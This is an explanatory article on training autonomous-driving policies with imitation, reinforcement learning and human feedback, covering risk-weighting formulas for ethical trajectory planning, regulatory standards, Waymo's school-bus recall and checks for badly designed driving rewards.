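# Using feedback to train self-driving policies for ethical and risk-aware driving

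## How a driving policy learns and where feedback enters

A self-driving car's policy is the rule that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write the policy by hand, but much current research trains a neural network instead, using either imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches recorded human drives. Reinforcement learning lets the network act, mostly in a simulator, gives it a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts it to increase the total reward. People can supply the recorded drives, say which of two manoeuvres was better, or take the wheel when the car does something they dislike. Each gives the network different information and takes a different amount of human time.

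### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose a car has caught up with a cyclist on a narrow two-way road while oncoming traffic is still some distance away. The car can stay behind the cyclist or cross the centre line to pass.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this scene, it consists of the positions and speeds of the car (the "ego vehicle"), the bicycle and the oncoming vehicle, and the layout of the road. An action, a, is what the ego vehicle does for one time step. It can be a steering angle and an acceleration or, in coarser designs, a choice such as "follow" or "pass". A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action, so it accounts for the chance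 that the cyclist swerves round a pothole. The reward, r, is the number received for each step. The policy, written π(a | s), assigns a probability to every action in every state.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a cyclist's glance back two seconds ago matters, the state has to include it. A real car never observes the full state, for example because a bend hides whatever is behind it. When the policy must work from partial observations, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

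Training does not chase the next reward alone. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

For example, suppose that on the narrow road the car earns 1 point for each second at full speed, 0.4 points for each second behind the bicycle, and −1,000 for a collision, which ends the episode. Over 20 seconds, with γ set to 0.95, passing at once without a crash returns about 12.8, while waiting eight seconds for the road to clear and then passing safely returns about 8.8. The best policy therefore passes at once whenever the chance of an immediate collision is below about 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. No driving instructor would accept that risk to avoid an eight-second wait, and nobody wrote it down as acceptable, but the three point values imply it.

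### Copying drivers and learning from consequences

Imitation does not need such numbers. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give a higher probability to the action a that the human driver took in each recorded state s. It does this by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recordings. If most recorded drivers hung back from cyclists until they had a clear view, the policy should tend to do the same.

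Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how small errors compound when the policy drives for itself. If the car drifts slightly towards the centre line, it is in a position that careful human drivers were seldom in, so the recordings contain little about how to get back, and the next error may be larger. The usual measure of success, distance from the human's trajectory (the vehicle's path and timing over a few seconds), is also crude, because a trajectory that brakes hard and a smooth one can score the same. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the policy may copy people's bad driving along with the good. For example, a policy trained on drivers who squeeze past bicycles will learn to do so too.

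Reinforcement learning tackles the compounding errors directly, because the policy drives during training and meets the results of its own drift. Its weak point is the reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested both methods and their combination at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their reward was deliberately simple: it penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. A policy trained on this reward alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly. The combined version maximised both objectives at once:

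expected return + λ × average log π(a | s) over the recorded drives

where λ sets the weight of imitation. On the hardest scenarios it cut failures, meaning collisions and departures from the road, by over 38 per cent compared with imitation alone. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the ego vehicle, so the result says little about give and take with a cyclist. The reward is also the same for a gap of 1.1 metres as for a gap of three. Anything the policy learned about leaving generous room, it learned from the human drivers.

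Many recent systems train a policy by imitation first and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, a stage that Yang and colleagues call post-training. Trial and error achieves more when the policy can already drive, and a penalty for straying from the imitated policy helps preserve that ability. However, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a manoeuvre that the policy never tries. If the imitated policy always passes the cyclist within a few seconds, a reward for patience has no patient behaviour to reinforce.

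The second stage can use much less data than the first. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 94 hours of recorded driving, then fine-tuned it on 479 scenes for which people had scored possible trajectories. The model's score on Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which measures how closely a planned trajectory matches those that people rated highly, rose from 7.91 to 7.99 on a scale from 4 to 10. The gain was small, and the fine-tuning used the same score as its reward. The test is also open-loop, meaning that it scores the plan without letting the car drive it.

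*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* argues against training with imitation first and reinforcement second, and instead trains a branch for each in parallel. There is less dispute about combining the two methods. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) judges reinforcement learning most useful as a complement to imitation, for interacting with traffic and recovering from the policy's own mistakes.

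### What people can tell the learner

Four kinds of human feedback recur in driving research.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner receives | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives: waits behind the cyclist, then passes | An action for every state along the way | The whole drive, though many people would be driving anyway |
| Comparison | Looks at two trajectories and picks the better | An ordering, with no measure of how much better | One judgement per pair, no driving |
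| Rating | Scores a trajectory on a scale | A number for that trajectory | One considered score per trajectory, plus training in the scale |
| Takeover | Watches the policy drive, seizes the controls and drives until satisfied | A sign that something was wrong, then a short demonstration | Constant attention, including long stretches when nothing happens |

Comparisons suit cases like the cyclist because most people could say which of two passes they would rather see, even though few could say what score a gap of 1.2 metres deserves. Yang and colleagues make the same point about driving in general, where the question is often which of several feasible trajectories is most appropriate. However, a comparison provides little information if the two trajectories barely differ. One way to apply a limited number of answers to new situations is to train a reward model, a network that predicts people's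 judgements.

Collecting ratings takes several steps. For *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's collection of rare driving situations, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had raters watch a 20-second scene, find the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible, and write down why they chose it. A model then proposed up to 64 trajectories, and a filter cut them to a dozen or fewer. The rater chose three of these, at least one of them good, and scored each. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when faults coincide. Under these deductions alone, a pass that is unsafely close to the cyclist but otherwise faultless keeps 8 points, and a needlessly hesitant wait keeps 9, only one point more.

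Takeovers can take little extra effort to collect when drivers are already supervising the car. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered 11,162 usable segments from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, each with up to 30 seconds of driving on either side of the takeover. But drivers often step in late, or when the car was doing nothing wrong. Training the policy to imitate their recorded responses raised its success rate in reconstructed scenes from 70.87 to 75.30 per cent. Selectively replacing the training target for the period before each takeover, sometimes with an earlier version of the driver's correction, raised it to 81.60 per cent.

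Human attention is the scarce resource in feedback-based training. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) write in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* that consistently good feedback is time-consuming and at times nearly impossible to obtain, because even experts tire and lose concentration.

### Scores and principles without a human judge

Partly for that reason, much of what researchers call feedback doesn't come from people. A programmed score applies fixed rules to a trajectory. The widely used Predictive Driver Model Score, for example, combines measures of collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Such scores are easy to produce and repeatable, but Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often don't capture whether a car yielded at the right moment or changed lanes naturally.

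The word "preference" is especially confusing here because it refers to any data that pairs a better trajectory with a worse one, regardless of who or what ranked them. DriveDPO, a method that Yang and colleagues review, builds its pairs from similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores. *VL-DPO* (2026) gets them from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. *Poutine* relies partly on human judgment. People scored three trajectories per scene once, and a formula then scored every new trajectory by its distance from those three.

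Ethical principles can also be written as formulas. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that generates many trajectories, computes the risk each one poses to each road user, and picks the one with the lowest value of a cost function. One term in that function is the average risk across everyone. Another is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which penalizes trajectories that have a low total risk but put one person in great danger. Nobody rates the trajectories. The moral judgement is made in choosing the terms and their weights, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to social consensus, using equal ones in their own tests. They also describe a maximum acceptable risk, which they illustrate with the cyclist case. Passing would exceed the limit and staying behind would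 not, so the car stays behind. This planner does not learn its driving from a reward, although a trainer could build the same formulas into one.

### Whose risk

Risk in this work means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. On the narrow road, the result depends heavily on whose harm is counted. Suppose a tight pass has a one-in-1,000 chance of contact, with harm of 0.01 to the passengers and 0.5 to the cyclist on a scale from 0 to 1. The cyclist's risk is fifty times the passengers'. If an oncoming van appears, the car can give it more room by moving closer to the bicycle, which lowers the passengers' risk and raises the cyclist's. A policy trained to minimise risk to its own passengers may well do this, because the move counts as a reduction in risk under its training objective.

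Ethics and risk are separate problems because a technique can reduce risk very well without determining who should bear the risk that remains. Goodall (2020), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that distributing risk to other road users is an ethical decision, and that it should take account of how vulnerable people are, whether they take on the risk voluntarily, and whether they consent to it. For example, a cyclist has not agreed to extra danger so that a car can save eight seconds.

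Two simulation studies suggest that the redistribution of risk is real and that a car can reverse some of it with a modest increase in its own risk. Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. Compared with a planner that considered only the car's own risk, their planner left the car's risk about the same and lowered the risk to vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them). Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used 683 scenarios. When the car weighed everyone's risk, its own risk was roughly 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher than when it considered only itself, while the risk per other road user was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. Total risk was highest when the car considered only others, because its own risk rose so much.

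These results are changes in computed risk, and the evidence on injuries is weaker. In Geisslinger and colleagues' simulated crashes, harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes. In both studies, other road users did not react to the car.

### From control problems to driving and the order of work

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the mathematics to Richard Bellman's work on optimal control in the 1950s, long before researchers used human feedback. Bellman's work assumed that the designer could state the goal as a number. Early work on learning from human evaluations, including an influential 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, used people's judgements of behaviour in control problems where the goal was hard to state that way. From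 2019 researchers applied the idea to language models, and it later became central to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Driving researchers were meanwhile experimenting with human interventions, and then borrowed heavily from the language-model methods. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes recent examples, including TrajHF, which fine-tunes a planner towards human driving preferences, and DriveDPO, which uses strict preference pairs. The paper's own method drops the pairs and uses each trajectory separately.

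Training a self-driving policy to be ethical and risk-aware starts with defining acceptable driving, including how much room a car must leave a cyclist and what justifies crossing the centre line. Developers then write a reward and check which behaviour it encourages, or learn one from comparisons and ratings. Separate research uses moral judgements about unavoidable collisions as training data. Learning from human takeovers requires a policy that can already drive to some extent. Language and vision-language models can provide feedback where people are too slow or too expensive. Constraints and risk measures limit how much danger the policy may accept to make progress. Finally, developers test in simulators whether the policy can handle situations such as passing a cyclist without human help, and assess how far the results support the claims made for it.

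## Stating what ethically acceptable driving requires

Before a developer can train a policy to give cyclists enough room, or test whether it does, someone has to decide how much room is enough. They must choose something a computer can measure, such as the gap between the car's side and the handlebar, and set a standard for it, say 1.5 metres. They also need a way to measure how serious a shortfall is, such as multiplying the missing distance by how long it lasts. Passing at 1.4 metres for half a second then scores 0.05 metre-seconds, while passing at 0.5 metres for three seconds scores 3. Finally, they must decide what the car should do when keeping the gap would mean breaking another rule, such as the ban on crossing a solid centre line.

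Developers can use the resulting number in training, either as a penalty in the reward or as a quantity the policy must keep below a limit. They can also keep it out of training and use it only as a pass mark, so the policy never learns to exploit it. Either way, the number leaves out part of the original ethical requirement. A car that follows a metre behind the cyclist's back wheel for a minute, then passes with two metres to spare, has a shortfall of zero, even though cyclists would find the close following inconsiderate.

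People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether the standard and the priorities should come from a calculation of risk, traffic law, a strict ranking, or public opinion.

### Sharing out risk

Every manoeuvre puts some risk on somebody, even staying in lane at a steady speed, so a rule for sharing risk applies to all driving and not only emergencies. The rule also accounts for uncertainty because it uses probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits already trade safety against traffic flow, without anyone stating how much safety is given up for how much flow. A formula makes such a trade-off explicit, so people can debate it.

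Their planner first needs a risk figure for each person. It predicts where everyone is likely to be over the next few seconds and computes the probability of a collision at each moment. It then estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the change in speed the crash would cause the person, which grows with the other party's mass and the speed of impact. The constants come from US crash records, with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The model omits age and gender by design. The risk Rᵢ to person i is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along the trajectory.

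Four terms then turn the risks to n people into a cost:

- Lowest average risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people
- Protection of the worst off: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)ᵏ, with k at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 up to but not including 1

The planner adds them up with weights:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

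The average is the utilitarian part. The worst-off term comes from the philosopher John Rawls and depends only on the harm, not on its probability. Because H is at most 1, raising it to a power shrinks it, which keeps very unlikely injuries from dominating every decision.

When someone creates a danger, the responsibility term J_R subtracts part of their own risk from the average risk, J_B. This can apply to a road user who breaks a traffic rule, drives a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the conflict, as the following driver has in a rear-end crash. Geisslinger and colleagues give both terms the same weight, w_B, so that the planner never gains from endangering the person responsible. But their preprint divides J_B by the number of people, n, and doesn't divide J_R. With three people, any responsibility value r above one third would therefore make that person's danger count in a trajectory's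 favour, considering only these two terms. Dividing J_R by n as well fixes this.

The fifth principle is a cap on risk, R_max. The planner must choose a trajectory that stays under the cap and passes its other validity checks, if one exists. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and picks the trajectory with the lowest risk cost.

### Two manoeuvres and the weights that decide between them

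Suppose a car has to choose between manoeuvres A and B. This example uses far higher risks than those in ordinary driving to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Occupant | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Average risk | Average gap between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.013 |

A has the lower average because it leaves the pedestrian with nearly all the risk. In B the three people carry similar amounts of risk, and the total is slightly higher. If only the average and equality terms are used, the choice between A and B depends on how those terms are weighted.

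| Weight on average | Weight on equality | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.080 | 0.090 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.086 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.082 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.052 | B |

The planner picks A only if it weights the average more than about 10.7 times as heavily as equality. It therefore picks A when the weights are 95 to 5 but not when they are 90 to 10, though a developer might consider those settings much the same.

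Responsibility changes the break-even point. If the pedestrian stepped out against a red light and r is 0.5, dividing J_R by three removes half of the pedestrian's risk from the average. The average falls to 0.047 for A and 0.077 for B, and A is now preferred once the average has about 3.6 times the weight of equality.

The worst-off term can favour the manoeuvre that is more likely to hit the person it is meant to protect. Suppose the pedestrian would be hurt most in either case. In A the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.4 and the harm is 0.5. In B the car is moving faster, so the chance is 0.1 and the harm is 0.8. These figures give the same risks as in the table, 0.20 and 0.08. With all three weights equal and k set to 1, the cost is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so the car takes A, even though A is four times as likely to hit the pedestrian. Raising k to 11 reverses the choice again.

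A cap of R_max = 0.15 rules out manoeuvre A whatever the weights. If R_max is 0.05, both manoeuvres exceed it, so the choice still depends on the weights.

The principles can still be useful, but their names are a poor guide to their effects, so a developer has to try them on specific cases. Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility, the most contentious of the five principles, out of their simulations because the other road users couldn't react to the car.

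### Law and the duty of care

A developer who starts from the law can leave many of these weights to legislatures, which have already decided who must yield and how fast cars may go near a school. Other people know those rules and rely on them, so a pedestrian can predict a car that stops at red lights much better than one that minimises a weighted sum. Where no specific rule applies, drivers still owe a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Driving past a crowd of children at the speed limit may breach that duty even if it breaks no speed rule.

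Christian Gerdes of Stanford University and colleagues are among the engineers who begin from duties of this kind. Geisslinger and colleagues class the Stanford group's 2017 work on vehicle control as deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties. Geisslinger's group also borrows from the legal approach in its own planner. To decide whether someone has broken a rule, the planner computes the area that person could physically and lawfully reach. If a predicted collision lies inside that area, the person isn't responsible under traffic rules.

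"Reasonable" is hard to specify because it has no numerical definition. Kauppinen, a philosopher whom Geisslinger and colleagues cite on responsibility, finds a similar problem in judging blame, since a car can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for his life. Laws can also conflict. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line, a law-abiding car is stuck until the van's driver comes back, so even a developer committed to the law needs some way to decide which rule takes priority.

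### Ranking rules or people

One way is to rank the rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the system that nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, used on its cars. Each rule is a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, much like the shortfall in passing distance above. In the simplest case, the car compares two possible outcomes on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked against each other, and then some outcomes can't be ranked either. Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, which matters to a company that wants one core set of rules with local additions for each city.

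Ranking rules by priority is attractive because no gain on a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one. If avoiding collisions ranks above saving time, no amount of time saved can justify a collision, whereas a weighted sum would permit one if the saving were large enough. Inspectors can also read a ranking, which they cannot do with a neural network.

Some planners instead rank road users by priority. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes one that reduces each road user's collision risk in that order. In the example above, this planner selects B if the pedestrian ranks first and A if the cyclist or the occupant does.

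The strictness of the ranking is also a weakness, because a tiny difference in one person's risk can override a large difference in another's. If the pedestrian comes first and two manoeuvres give the pedestrian risks of 0.0800 and 0.0801, the car must take the first, even if it raises the cyclist's risk from 0.01 to 0.30. The risk estimates are not nearly accurate enough to justify that choice. Developers can treat small differences as ties, but someone must then decide how small, which reintroduces the exchange rate that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

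### Asking the public

Measurement cannot determine the correct weight for equality or the correct cap on risk. These choices affect everyone who uses a road, including people who will never own a self-driving car, which is a good democratic reason to ask them what the values should be. This is why Geisslinger and colleagues propose user studies as their next step.

They also regard choice by individual users as important, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus among all road users. They cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. If the passenger sets the weights, a cyclist outside the car has no say in them. Answers also differed between countries in the Moral Machine, a large online survey about unavoidable crashes. Survey respondents could hardly be asked to pick a value for w_E, so researchers would have to infer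 the weight from how respondents compare particular manoeuvres.

### Unavoidable collisions or everyday driving

The public debate began with trolley problems, in which a car must hit one person or another. Li and Okhrin argue that the emphasis on such rare cases obscures the choices cars make constantly, such as how closely to follow, when to yield to pedestrians and how to behave at busy junctions. Cars kill and injure many pedestrians in crashes that involve no such dilemma. Li and Okhrin quote US figures of 7,522 pedestrians killed and over 67,000 injured in 2022.

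Everyday choices also determine whether an emergency arises, so the ethical decision can be one made earlier, such as how fast to drive. Suppose a child runs out six metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 15 miles per hour, it stops in about 5.2 metres, but at 25 miles per hour it is still moving at about 21 miles per hour when it hits the child.

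In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child in similar surroundings, near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked cars were nearby, and a careful driver would slow down for any of these. A responsibility discount could work badly here, since Geisslinger and colleagues' planner cannot treat a child who runs into the road differently from an adult.

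People who defend the study of dilemmas have good replies. Rare events happen regularly in a large fleet, and Waymo's cars were already covering about two million miles a week when the NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. A policy will also do something in an unavoidable crash whether or not anyone has considered it, and if no one has, a side effect of the reward will determine what it does. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2019 that ordinary design choices involve a milder form of the same conflict. They compared these choices to the bull bar, a metal guard on the front of a car that protects the occupants but makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians. A few centimetres of lane position, repeated over millions of trips, also affect who gets hurt.

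That last argument also supports the other side, because how to shift small risks over many trips is a question about everyday driving. A forced choice between two victims reveals little about how people think a car should drive day to day. Someone who would swerve to hit one person instead of two has not said how much room a cyclist should get. Everyday choices are therefore the better target for training, because they are frequent, people can judge them, and a developer can check the result.

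Dilemmas are still useful for testing a formula, as Geisslinger and colleagues' own cost function shows. Suppose a planner must choose between two manoeuvres that affect two people, neither of them at fault. The first puts a risk of 0.9 on one person and none on the other, and the second puts 0.9 on both. The average term is 0.45 for the first manoeuvre and 0.9 for the second, while the equality term is 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second. With equal weights the totals are 1.35 and 0.9, so the planner endangers both people because that is more equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The problem would be hard to spot in everyday driving, where the risks are close to zero.

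### What official texts require

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued 20 rules in 2017. In unavoidable accidents, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rules add that genuine dilemmas cannot be fully standardised in advance. Geisslinger and colleagues read the German code as supporting balancing risks. That reading is plausible for ordinary driving, but once a crash is certain, minimising average risk comes uncomfortably close to offsetting victims.

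The European Commission's expert group followed in 2020 with 20 recommendations. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, calls for shared ethical principles for managing risk, and wants vulnerable road users to have protection similar to other people's. It doesn't consider any single principle sufficient. Both documents are advisory, and neither gives weights for balancing the principles.

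Binding standards mostly compare the car with a good driver. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a Statement of Safety Principles, which defines what "safe" means for a self-driving car. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade body, the draft sets a standard of safety "equivalent to a careful and competent human driver", with ten principles based on observable behaviour and no numerical targets. techUK considers this a significantly higher standard than the average driver meets. It supports the draft but wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context, which would make them harder to turn into a test. As of October 2026, the government was still analysing responses, and Parliament had not yet approved a final version.

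The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted a similar standard in two legal forms on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, and Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The UN Regulation is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, and binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada may each choose to turn into domestic law.

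The binding version voted on in June can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the proof is a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, which the authorities review. The system must also obey traffic law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation's driving clauses, under which the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision.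 There are no quantitative thresholds. The clauses that Sidley quotes leave open whose injuries the car should reduce when it can make a crash milder for its passenger or for a cyclist, but not for both.

The forum's draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers decide how to establish what a competent and careful driver would do. They can compare the system with a reference driver, check its behaviour directly, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed to be better. Manufacturers must explain their choice and account for national differences. This seems to allow human ratings as evidence, if the manufacturer can defend its choice of raters. Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the requirements, which would presumably stop a policy from continuing to learn on the road after approval.

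### The stopped school bus

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped until the signals end. It's hard to think of a traffic rule that raises fewer philosophical questions, yet Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' behaviour. With that change, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus might be impeding it, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The features for avoiding obstruction were older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before.

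The cars had two sensible norms but gave priority to the wrong one. Waymo says it changed the software so that it no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying put for the bus. A strict ranking would have helped if someone had thought to rank those two rules. But the failure was triggered by a change in prediction, not in any rule. That is a reason to test whether the whole system follows its norms after every release.

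The case also illustrates a problem with relying on computed risk alone. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour and said its pedestrian-detection sensors were fully working while the cars drove past. A planner that detected no child nearby could assign a very low risk to passing the bus. The law still requires a stop, because children may come from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them.

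Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the NHTSA to Waymo, the Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying that its software fixes were sufficient.

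On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Typical driving would have been a poor standard on that street, which is one reason to use a careful driver as the standard instead. Human feedback can also be wrong, as the assistant's answer was here after the car had stopped correctly.

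In November 2026 the NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of how often the cars waited when they encountered a stopped school bus, because violations can go unnoticed or uncited.

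## Writing a reward function and checking what it prefers

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward even for a rule as clear as stopping for a school bus. A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum of terms, such as points for progress and a penalty for a collision. Simple arithmetic can reveal the trade-offs these weights imply before training begins.

### A driving reward, term by term

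CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, came with an example in 2017. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give its reward for each time step as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is the change since the previous step. Here, d is progress along the shortest route in metres, v is speed in kilometres per hour, and c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two variables, s and o, are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the other lane, respectively.

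A metre of progress is worth one point, so every other term can be measured in metres. Speeding up from a standstill to 60 km/h is worth three metres. The penalty for driving fully onto the pavement is two metres, but the car gets them back when it returns to the road, so the total penalty is the same for a kilometre on the pavement as for a second there. The penalty for a crash that wrecks the car is a fiftieth of a millimetre. The crash also ends the trip, so the car loses whatever reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. That loss is the main deterrent, and it shrinks as the car nears its destination.

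Even the progress term can miss differences that matter to passengers. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, because it never strands anyone halfway.

Other designers give points for speed at every time step, so it is natural to measure their collision penalties in driving time. The table shows how long a car must drive well to earn back the penalty for hitting another vehicle, at the speeds Knox and colleagues assume for good driving.

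| Published reward | Collision penalty | Points per second of good driving | Time to earn the penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's example, 2017 | 0.00002 | 16.7 | About a millionth of a second |
| CIRL, urban driving, 2018 | 100 | 600 | 0.17 seconds |
| Highway driving, 2019 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 seconds |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 49 | 0.20 seconds |
| Urban driving, 2020 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 seconds |
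| Two-level urban planner, 2020 | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 seconds |

Lane-keeping terms are meant to stop the car from wandering, but they also affect how it passes a cyclist. CIRL deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second in which the car overlaps the oncoming lane, and 100 points once for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. A car that crosses the centre line for four seconds to give a cyclist room therefore loses 4,000 points, while one that squeezes past inside its lane loses none unless it hits someone. The oncoming-lane penalty is presumably meant to prevent head-on crashes, but it also discourages the wide pass that most people would want.

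### Eight checks and what they found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined the rewards of 10 in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They propose eight checks. Four of them identify faults in the reward itself:

- It includes hints about how to drive that could change which policy is best.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order to almost everyone.
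- It tolerates more risk than people would accept.
- It contains a loophole, such as points for progress that a car can collect by driving in circles.

The other four are warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

The ranking check is the simplest. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 rewards allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash the higher total. Under CARLA's reward, for a one-kilometre trip, the crash scores 501 and the parked car 0. One of the seven came from a racing video game and can't fairly be held to road-safety standards, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

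The two rewards that passed then faced the risk check. It asks what chance of success, p, would make setting off exactly as good as staying parked:

return when parked = p × return on arrival + (1 − p) × return after a crash

One of the two trained cars to cross intersections with an obstructed view. It deducts 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −1 for staying put until time runs out, 0.8 for crossing safely and −10.1 for crashing on the way. That makes p about 0.835, so crossing is worthwhile until the chance of a crash reaches 16.5 per cent, or roughly one crash every 110 metres. The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, tolerates about one crash per kilometre. (The preprint misprints one of the returns behind this figure, but the result agrees with the reward as described.)

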